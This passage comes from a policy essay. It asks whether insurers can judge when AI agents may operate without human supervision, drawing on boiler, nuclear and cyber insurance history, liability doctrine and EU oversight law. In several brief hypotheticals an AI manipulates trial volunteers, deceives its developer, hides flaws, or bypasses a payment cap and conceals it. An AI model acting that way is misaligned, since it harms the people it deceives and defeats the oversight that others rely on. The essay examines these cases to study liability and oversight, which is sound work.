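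Fitch maintains that inspection reduced losses relative to premiums, but gives no figures. National counts show no clear improvement. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that HSB had counted 170 explosions the previous year, which killed 259 people. The engineering handbook *Steam* lists 198 explosions in 1887 and about the same average over ten years. The explosion rate per boiler may still have fallen, since industry was installing many more boilers. Judging the insurers' effect would require separate rates for insured and uninsured boilers.

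For comparison, Fitch reports that most railway locomotives had uninsured boilers, and that these exploded noticeably less often after a federal commission took control of their design and inspection. The evidence covers only a year or two, but it suggests that inspection can improve safety without an insurer.

The worst disasters also caused losses much larger than the amount insurers stood to lose. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and destroying about $250,000 of property. Insurers at the time considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler appropriate. Almost fifty years of insurance had not produced a standard that every boiler had to meet. The public outcry over the explosion led Massachusetts to endorse a set of boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first Boiler Code, according to ASME's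 *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

States later gave insurers an official role. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Report of Insurer; Exemption from Inspection*, a boiler that an insurer covers and regularly inspects needs no state inspection after the first. The insurer must send the state a report within 21 days of each inspection. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations contain a similar exemption, which requires the insurer's inspectors to hold certificates of competence, visit at least once a year and give the owner a written list of violations.

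These laws let an insurer's employee do an inspection in place of a public official, to a standard the state has set. The public authority keeps the results and issues the operating certificate, as Cincinnati Insurance explains to its customers. The laws don't treat a policy or a low premium as evidence of safety.

Minnesota also requires an insurer to tell the state within 30 days if it stops covering a boiler. British insurers had no such duty when they dropped a dangerous boiler, and insurers that decline to renew cover for an AI agent have none today. If suppliers or a regulator received such notices about AI agents, a refusal to renew could become a much more useful warning. The notice would have to say why the cover ended, because the company may have found a cheaper policy.

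### Underwriters Laboratories tested products instead of customers

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues recount. Fire insurers paid when faulty equipment burned down a building, but they could hardly inspect every lamp in the buildings they covered. A laboratory could test a design once, and anyone who bought the lamp, insured or not, could see from its mark that it had passed.

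The mark's legal role doesn't depend on insurance either. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration checks whether laboratories are competent and recognises those that are. It accepts electrical equipment for workplaces if one of these laboratories, of which UL is one of several, has checked and certified the product.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) doesn't pay for the damage if a lamp with its mark burns down a factory. Its history therefore supports independent testing more than the idea that a tester must bear the losses. Insurers still mattered because they had a financial reason to fund the tests before any regulator required them. It is hard to say how many fires UL prevented, since wiring, fuses and building rules also improved.

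A shared test could solve part of the cost problem for AI agents. An insurer may not find it worthwhile to spend $50,000 testing one company's invoice agent, but if a thousand companies use the same agent, the test costs $50 per company. A lamp's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, but an agent's setup differs between companies and changes with updates. A mark for agents would have to specify the version and the permissions, and it would lapse when either changed.

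### Was the early price of nuclear insurance accurate?

In the early 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, which nobody sold. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved this problem. Insurers pooled their money to cover the first $60 million of harm to the public, the government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped liability at the total. An amendment in 1975 kept the cap but began to replace the government's share with payments that all reactor operators would owe after an accident.

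The insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect and rate plants. A plant's rating can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The engineers could have based their ratings on the regulator's reports, but INPO usually keeps its index private, so the correlation with it is reasonable evidence that the engineers can tell a better plant from a worse one.

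Trout also argues that insurers estimated the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and concluded that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading government report, from 1975, had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked back at actual events, and the insurers' figure was much closer.

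This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a price contained real information about safety, but it is limited because a premium also pays for capital, as it does for an AI agent. Suppose an insurer charges $250,000 a year to cover one reactor up to $100 million. If the whole premium is for expected losses, the insurer must think there is a 1 in 400 chance each year of paying the full limit. An insurer that believed the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would expect to lose only $5,000 a year, but it would still charge $250,000 if it held $4.9 million of capital for the reactor and its investors wanted a 5 percent return. The high premium may therefore have reflected insurers' understanding of reactors or just their dislike of a risk they didn't understand.

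The later record also doesn't fit the insurers' figure. The United States has operated roughly 100 reactors for most of the time since 1980. At an annual risk of 1 in 400 per reactor, about eleven would have suffered core damage by now, and none has. Reactors probably became much safer after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have been right about the plants of the 1970s. But anyone who kept relying on that price would have greatly overestimated the danger.

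The state carried the worst of the risk, but this didn't make the insurers' estimate of how often accidents happen less accurate, because even a moderately serious accident could use up their $60 million. As with any policy limit, though, they had no reason to estimate how bad the worst accident could be. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, although its members now pass less of the risk to reinsurers.

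Nuclear plant operators also insure each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, they created Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers members' own losses, such as damage to a plant and the cost of replacing its electricity.

Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers a good part of the credit. Insurers probably deserve some credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. We can't isolate what insurance added by comparing insured reactors with uninsured ones, because there was no comparable uninsured group.

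### Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, offer discounts to customers who adopted them, and update their advice every year, much faster than a regulator could.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but the rest of the plan failed. Most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security get little or no discount. They rely on long questionnaires that ask, for example, whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company can truthfully answer yes even if some old accounts don't use it. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose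 far more than insurers had expected, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Claims didn't teach insurers as much as officials had hoped, either. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack. Those lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were missing, because a victim could use it in court. Keeping no record protects the policyholder from a lawsuit and the insurer from a larger claim, but makes both less able to prevent the next attack.

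Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require such controls, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which ones work best. Neither side measures how many attacks the requirements have prevented.

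The two sides also disagree less about prices than they seem to. Trout points out that cyber insurance has usually been profitable. In 2017 insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses. He acknowledges that this shows only that prices were high enough on average. He also acknowledges that insurers kept their losses down with exclusions and low limits.

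Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when people suddenly worked from home on badly protected systems. This is probably part of the explanation, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the jump in ransomware claims from 2019, before the pandemic, so insurers seem to have failed to foresee more than the pandemic's effects.

Trout thinks even a crude price can reduce risk, because it makes companies do less of the risky activity. If an insurer charges $13 for every payment the invoice agent makes, the company has a reason to give the agent fewer payments. But the price gives it no reason to block payments to newly changed bank accounts, because the charge is $13 per payment whether or not it does. Such a price is therefore nearly useless to a company deciding whether it still needs its clerk.

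### Where researchers have measured an effect

The best studies of insurers' influence come from other kinds of insurance. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did then became 30 percent safer. Unlike the boiler records, the study separates the tendency of careful people to choose inspection from the effect of inspection on how careful they are.

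However, another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers take less care. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to make firms more careless, but insurance against rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to reduce them. Trout thinks this is because a large loss can bankrupt the insurer, so it can't wait to learn about the risk from claims.

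The frequent losses from an invoice agent look more like minor pollution than an oil spill. An insurer can lose money on a few such agents, raise its prices the next year and never find out what went wrong.

### The debate about insurers as private regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, compares insurers to regulators because both have to work out how harm happens and which precautions are worth taking. Insurers can refuse cover, adjust premiums, inspect, write safety codes, pay for research and reject claims from customers who broke the rules. Car insurers, for example, tested how well cars protect people in crashes long before the government did.

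Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers, especially specialised ones, sometimes reduce harm, but think their usual incentives to do so are weak. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium and take the benefit. They also argue that a deductible isn't really regulation by insurance, since it works by leaving part of the loss uninsured. Bauer's finding that an underwriter acting alone would choose not to audit also suggests that insurers' incentives to reduce harm are weak.

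The competition argument fits the history well. HSB was the only boiler insurer in the United States for its first seventeen years, and the nuclear pool has a monopoly on some of the cover that operators must buy. Both invested heavily in inspection. Cyber insurers compete for customers, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that many keep using questionnaires because more intrusive assessments might drive them away. Testudo promises to spare its AI customers intrusive audits, which suggests that AI insurers feel the same pressure.

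Trout tries to settle the debate by asking what stops companies from taking enough care without insurance, and then whether an insurer has the means and motive to correct it. He applies this to developers of the most advanced AI models. They are racing each other, competitors benefit from their safety research without paying for it, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had paid for the harm. An insurer could therefore do a lot of good in principle.

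Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a legal requirement, and thinks a badly designed one would achieve little. He thinks that if the law made many AI companies buy modest policies, insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete on price and wait for claims, while the largest companies would buy cover from their own subsidiaries. He would instead require only a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes for $2 billion or more, ban them from using subsidiaries as insurers, and encourage them to form a mutual insurer. Insurers told him that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

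If Trout is right, insurers will probably do little to improve the agents that ordinary companies use. Industry insiders told him that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. The company with the invoice agent would buy far less coverage and be one of thousands of customers, as in the mandate he expects to fail. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

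### What boilers and reactors had that AI agents lack

Boilers and reactors change slowly. Many of the defects boiler inspectors found, such as scale and corrosion, develop over months, so an annual visit could catch them in time. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades. In cybersecurity, attackers change their methods as soon as a defence works, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. The same may be true of the invoice agent, because forgers adapt to it and its developer updates it.

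Insurers also need to learn from each other's claims. The Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims from anaesthesia, and doctors used the data to improve their practice. Trout and colleagues credit this with helping to reduce deaths sharply. A single insurer might have seen too few deaths to notice the pattern. Cyber insurers have begun to pool data on their losses, but only after decades of selling cover. AI insurers could start earlier if their lawyers let them record what went wrong.

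Clear liability matters because an insurer can cut its costs either by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove. In Britain the law made it very difficult for injured workers to win a claim over a boiler explosion. As a boilermaker told Parliament in 1871, "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Owners who rarely had to pay their victims had little reason to buy better inspection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) similarly argues that without liability, insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

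The Price-Anderson Act directed claims for a nuclear accident to the operator, which gave insurers less reason to argue over fault. In the 1910s, American states similarly made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Improvements in machines and working practices also contributed to the fall.

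Liability for AI agents is much less clear, and suppliers' contracts usually leave the loss with the customer. The customer's insurer can raise the premium or demand a tighter list of approved accounts, but it can't influence how the developer trains the model. The developer's insurer could, but it has little reason to because it won't pay for the loss.

Governments can also lose time by waiting for insurers. The Manchester association was founded partly to remove any excuse for government inspection, and boiler insurers lobbied against a bill for compulsory inspection in 1869. Parliament took until 1882 to pass even a law for investigating explosions. In the United States, officials hoped that insurers would collect data on cyberattacks, and Congress didn't require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks until ten years later, in 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff think an earlier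 law would also have helped insurers learn more about which safeguards work.

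## Should the law accept insurance as permission to operate unsupervised?

American states let a boiler insurer's inspector replace a public one, but the inspector must apply the state's standard. A law for AI agents could go further and let a company stop supervising an agent as soon as an insurer agrees to cover it. That would protect the public only if the insurer's price reflected all the harm the agent does. But the price of liability cover reflects only what other people can make the company pay, which can be a small part of that harm.

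### An agent that is cheap to insure and costly to others

Suppose a lender uses an agent to decide loan applications. Each year the agent refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid, and each of them pays $1,000 more for a loan elsewhere, a total of $1 million a year. Most never learn that the refusal was a mistake. One in 200 finds out and files a claim, and each claim costs the insurer $5,000 in compensation and legal fees. Expected claims are therefore $25,000 a year, and the premium with a 30 percent loading is $32,500.

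A loan officer who rechecked the refusals would cost $80,000 a year and correct 60 percent of the mistakes. That would save applicants $600,000 but lower the premium by only $19,500. The lender is $60,500 better off without the officer, unless it would have earned more than about $100 on each of the 600 extra loans the officer would have approved.

If the law accepted insurance as permission to operate unsupervised, this lender would get permission cheaply. The insurer could know exactly how often the agent errs and still charge only $32,500, because that is what the errors cost the insurer.

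### Harm that never reaches an insurer

The premium depends on the liability rule as well as on the agent. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists four forms of liability that matter most for insurance of this kind:

- Negligence requires people to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries.
- Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products.
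- The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities makes people pay for foreseeable harm from unusual, high-risk activities even if they were careful. This is a form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault.
- *Respondeat superior* makes employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work. Courts would have to decide whether an AI agent counts as an employee.

Suppose an agent does $100,000 of harm to outsiders each year. If its owner must pay for all of it, the premium is $130,000. If victims must prove carelessness and can do so in only one case in five, the premium is $26,000, although the agent is no safer. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that requiring companies to buy insurance wouldn't solve this, because premiums still wouldn't reflect the risk of harm for which companies aren't liable.

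Some harms leave no one who could realistically sue. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections. It also notes that many governments are immune from lawsuits, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it would have raised difficult questions about which country's courts and law applied.

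Other victims have a good claim against a company that can't pay. If a company has $2 million of assets and a $1 million policy, its victims can collect about $3 million at most. The company can lose only its $2 million, so it has roughly the same financial reason to prevent a $4 million accident as a $400 million one.

Contracts remove more of the harm from the insurer's calculation. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability, except for intellectual property claims, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the invoice company pays $6,000 a year for its model and a fault in the model misdirects $50,000, the company can recover at most $6,000 from the supplier. The supplier's insurer has no reason to price the other $44,000. The cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract. Weil and Arnold are fairly comfortable with companies dividing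 liability between themselves, but they make an exception for harm to third parties, who had no chance to bargain.

### Can punitive damages reach uninsurable risks?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has the most developed proposal for making AI companies pay for risks that exceed any insurance policy. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he starts from the point that negligence law is narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model will probably escape liability, even if releasing it was itself the dangerous decision. Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, so that developers pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they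 were.

Strict liability still fails for the largest harms. If an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate.

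His remedy is to charge for those catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages in cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate them. But the case would also be evidence that the system deceives people in ways its developer never intended, and a more capable system with the same flaw might hide it until it could do far more damage. Weil would make those responsible pay punitive damages for that risk.

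*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets the goal that companies should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a court could collect at most $1 billion from a developer and its insurers. Damages of $1 billion for each near miss would cover a catastrophe costing $1 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only one costing $10 billion if there were ten.

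The proposal depends heavily on frequent warnings, as the arithmetic shows and Weil acknowledges. If warnings turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with drugs.

Developers could also respond by preventing the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. For example, a company might train its model to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits without making a large deception less likely. Weil accepts this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

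To set these awards, a court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and then judge how closely the lawsuit relates to it. Even insurers, who have far more time and data, can't yet credibly estimate the probability of a fault shared by a thousand invoice agents. Weil hopes that technical researchers will develop methods for such estimates, but until they do, the awards could be little better than guesses.

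Large punitive damages might also drive insurers away. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring them could make liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether this would be good for society. Some American states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there would bear the full risk of them and the premium wouldn't reflect it.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want a smaller role for the courts, with tort law mainly filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers and their customers get most of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk.

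Weil's proposal targets developers of advanced models, and it would rarely matter for an invoice agent that pays a forger by mistake. It might matter a great deal if the agent bypassed the bank's daily cap and hid that it had done so. The company might have lost only $50,000, but a court following Weil could make the developer pay far more, because the incident would show that the model can defeat a control that others rely on.

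### Can stricter liability leave victims worse off?

Outsiders could learn more from an insurer's price if the owner of an agent had to pay for all the harm it caused. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that potential victims might pay too much for such a rule. His view carries some weight because he is the Reporter, or lead drafter, of an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI.

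Many tort scholars believe AI decisions are so opaque that victims usually won't be able to prove negligence or a defect. They therefore favor strict liability, under which the companies selling AI pay regardless of fault. In the abstract, which Robinette reproduces, Geistfeld objects that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. He argues that strict liability makes companies buy a second layer of cover for the same injuries, which customers pay for through higher prices.

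Suppose injuries from an AI product cost an average of $100 per customer each year. Health insurers pay for them and add $10 for their own expenses, so each customer bears $110. Strict liability then makes the product safer and reduces injury costs to $80. The health insurers' expenses fall to $8, but liability insurance adds $40 for claims staff and lawyers, so each customer now bears $128. At these invented expense rates, customers gain only if strict liability cuts injury costs by more than about 31 percent.

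This objection is serious when the victims are customers with good insurance, but much weaker for the invoice agent. A company's health insurance doesn't duplicate cover for a stolen payment, and someone who never bought the product doesn't pay its higher price. The refused loan applicants have no policy that pays them for a worse loan. Even for injuries, there may be less duplication than it seems, because health insurers can often recover their costs from whoever is liable.

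Geistfeld's argument also doesn't justify using insurance as a certificate. If the law keeps requiring victims to prove fault and they can't, companies will pay few claims, and liability cover will be cheap even for harmful agents. Legislators might reasonably choose that rule to save money on insurance and litigation, but they would then need another way to judge when an agent is safe enough to operate unsupervised.

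### Does cover make operators careless?

A large enough deductible made the invoice company keep its clerk, but no deductible would make the lender keep its loan officer. The officer costs $80,000 and would prevent only three of the five annual claims, which would save the lender $15,000 even if it had no insurance. A deductible can at best make a company as careful as it would be without insurance, and that may not be very careful where victims rarely claim.

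Insurers can also check what the company does after it buys the policy. Trout and colleagues suggest audits in two rounds, with time in between to fix any problems. A company that fixes them keeps its certificate and terms; otherwise it pays more or loses its cover at renewal. In the longer run, Trout and colleagues want cloud companies and model providers to send insurers data on how each agent runs, including whether the steps that require human approval trigger as designed. An insurer could then find out within days that the invoice company had switched off approval for changed bank details, but it still wouldn't know whether the clerk read the invoices before approving them.

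There is some evidence that insurance that comes with conditions doesn't make companies careless overall. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured firms, compared with 250 percent across the economy. But the firms that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

Insurance can also encourage criminals. Some scholars think it has encouraged ransomware attacks, because insured victims are more willing to pay a ransom. This seems less worrying for invoice fraud, because the forger gets the money as soon as the agent pays, whether or not an insurer later reimburses the company.

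The moral hazard would be worse if an insurance policy also counted as legal permission. A company that drops supervision today still has to worry that a court will call the decision careless. If the law allowed insured agents to operate unsupervised, the company could stop worrying about that as well as about paying the claim.

### What the law requires now

European law doesn't treat insurance as a substitute for human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, whether or not the systems are insured. According to the latest Singapore Consensus on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), the people overseeing a system must be able to stop it and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

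It doesn't apply yet, though. Allen reports that an amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Even then, the Act won't require the invoice company to keep its clerk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the rules that apply to them. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments isn't high-risk unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, and so is the lender's agent if it assesses individuals. Article 14 could therefore protect the loan applicants whose losses barely affect the premium.

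How much it would protect them is less clear. The lender must be able to override a refusal, but that doesn't require it to recheck every one. A lender could comply on paper by giving a stop button to one employee who pays little attention. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Insuring such an agent wouldn't make it compliant.

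European data protection law already restricts software from making decisions alone that seriously affect a person, such as refusing them credit. The lender may therefore need to offer some human involvement well before December 2027.

Allen describes AI laws and bills in the EU, Italy, Britain and several American states. None of them requires a company to insure an AI agent or accepts an insurance policy as proof that an agent is safe. He didn't try to find every such rule, so one could exist for a particular industry or place. Even for driverless cars, California requires proof that the operator can pay damages but judges safety separately.

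### Who would decide, who would pay, and how would permission end?

Several designs on offer would use insurance, independent checks or a record of good performance to decide how much freedom agents get. They differ most in who bears the cost of a wrong decision:

| Design | Who decides that supervision can stop? | Who pays if that was wrong? | How does permission end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover with a minimum limit | In effect the insurer | The insurer up to the limit, then the company and its victims | The insurer cancels or doesn't renew |
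| Allen's incident database, working group and backstop | Still the company | Insurers, then the industry and the government after a catastrophe | They create no permission |
| Trout and colleagues' shared infrastructure | The company, on terms its insurer sets | The insurer up to the limit, then the company and its victims | Failed tests lead to higher premiums or non-renewal |
| Licensed verifiers | The company, with some legal protection if a verifier approves | Often the victims, if the protection blocks their claims | The company loses the protection, for example for misleading the verifier |
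| Autonomy that agents earn (Bengio and colleagues) | The company that runs the agent | Whoever the law holds liable | The company brings back approval |

**Compulsory cover.** Massachusetts has required drivers to buy liability insurance since 1927, and Allen reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require it of AI companies, as they do of nuclear operators. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk in which Weil proposes minimum cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Such a rule would help victims collect compensation, but it would be a poor test of safety, because an insurer could sell the minimum policy without examining the buyer, and every company would have a reason to look for the insurer that examines its customers least.

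Compulsory cover would also give insurers power to stop agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Most large oil ports admit only tankers with liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used this requirement to reduce Iran's oil exports by cutting off insurance for ships that carried its crude, even though the ships were as seaworthy as before. A good invoice agent could similarly lose its permission because its insurer lost money that year or already covered too many agents on the same model.

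**Allen's proposals.** In his paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Allen recommends an incident database, a working group of state and federal officials on AI exclusions, a government backstop for catastrophes, and licensed verifiers. The working group would set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Lloyd's required something similar for cyber risks from 2019. These declarations would make it much easier for a supplier to find out what a company means when it says its agent is insured, but they wouldn't show whether the agent is safe.

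Abraham and Sharkey (2026) doubt that the market needs this much help. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover AI liability and specialised cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may be right about supply, but if almost any company can get cover for its agents, having it is weaker evidence that a particular agent can safely act unsupervised.

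The eight-part shared system that Trout and colleagues want insurers to build, from pooled incident data to claims handling, would give insurers a much better basis for deciding whether to cover an agent. But an agent could still keep its permission for too long. If an update makes it worse in February and the policy runs until December, the insurer may be unable to drop it for ten months. Quarterly tests would reveal the problem sooner, but they would help only if the policy let the insurer act on the results before renewal.

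**Licensed verifiers.** An independent verification organisation would test AI systems under a public licence. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five such organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A court would give a verifier's approval some weight as evidence in a lawsuit. A federal draft would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed verifier and have the check repeated every six months.

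A bill in Ohio goes furthest. If a verifier has approved a system, the law would presume that the company isn't liable for harms in the category the verifier checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material lie to the verifier, or serious risks that the company later concealed, so proving carelessness wouldn't be enough.

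Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that insurers who rely on a verifier would still have their own money at stake. The nonprofit Fathom, which devised this model, paid for Allen's paper.

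His point about insurers doesn't apply well to the Ohio bill. Suppose an approved agent does $100,000 of harm to outsiders each year and the presumption defeats nine claims in ten. The premium falls from $130,000 to $13,000, and the insurer has a tenth as much reason to check whether the verifier was right. Someone who judged safety by the premium would think the agent had become ten times safer. If courts accepted insurance itself as proof of reasonable care, insurers would likewise pay fewer claims, premiums would fall, and more companies could afford the policy that excused them. Weil and Arnold oppose giving companies legal protection in return for light measures such as outside verification. Trout and colleagues, who favour certification, also warn against blanket immunity for certified companies. Connecticut's version is safer because a court can still weigh the approval against other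 evidence.

Bengio and colleagues want companies to require less human approval as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They cite a Singaporean framework that keeps human checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. The invoice company could let the agent make routine payments without approval and have the clerk check changed bank details, where the clerk prevents most of the losses.

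This design fits the evidence better than a single decision to remove supervision, because the company can extend or withdraw freedom one kind of action at a time. But the company judges its own agent and saves money by judging it generously. The lender could truthfully report years of reliable performance if it counted only the mistakes that led to claims. Insurers could partly correct this by requiring their own tests, but Bengio and colleagues say methods for pricing agents' failures are still at an early stage.

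Withdrawing permission also requires someone to take over. If the invoice company loses its cover, about 40 payments each working day will need approval again. A company that dismissed its clerk two years earlier may have nobody who knows the suppliers well enough to spot a forged invoice. To preserve that ability, a regulator could require the company to have a trained employee process a sample of invoices by hand every month. The company would then save less by removing supervision, but it could restore it if needed.
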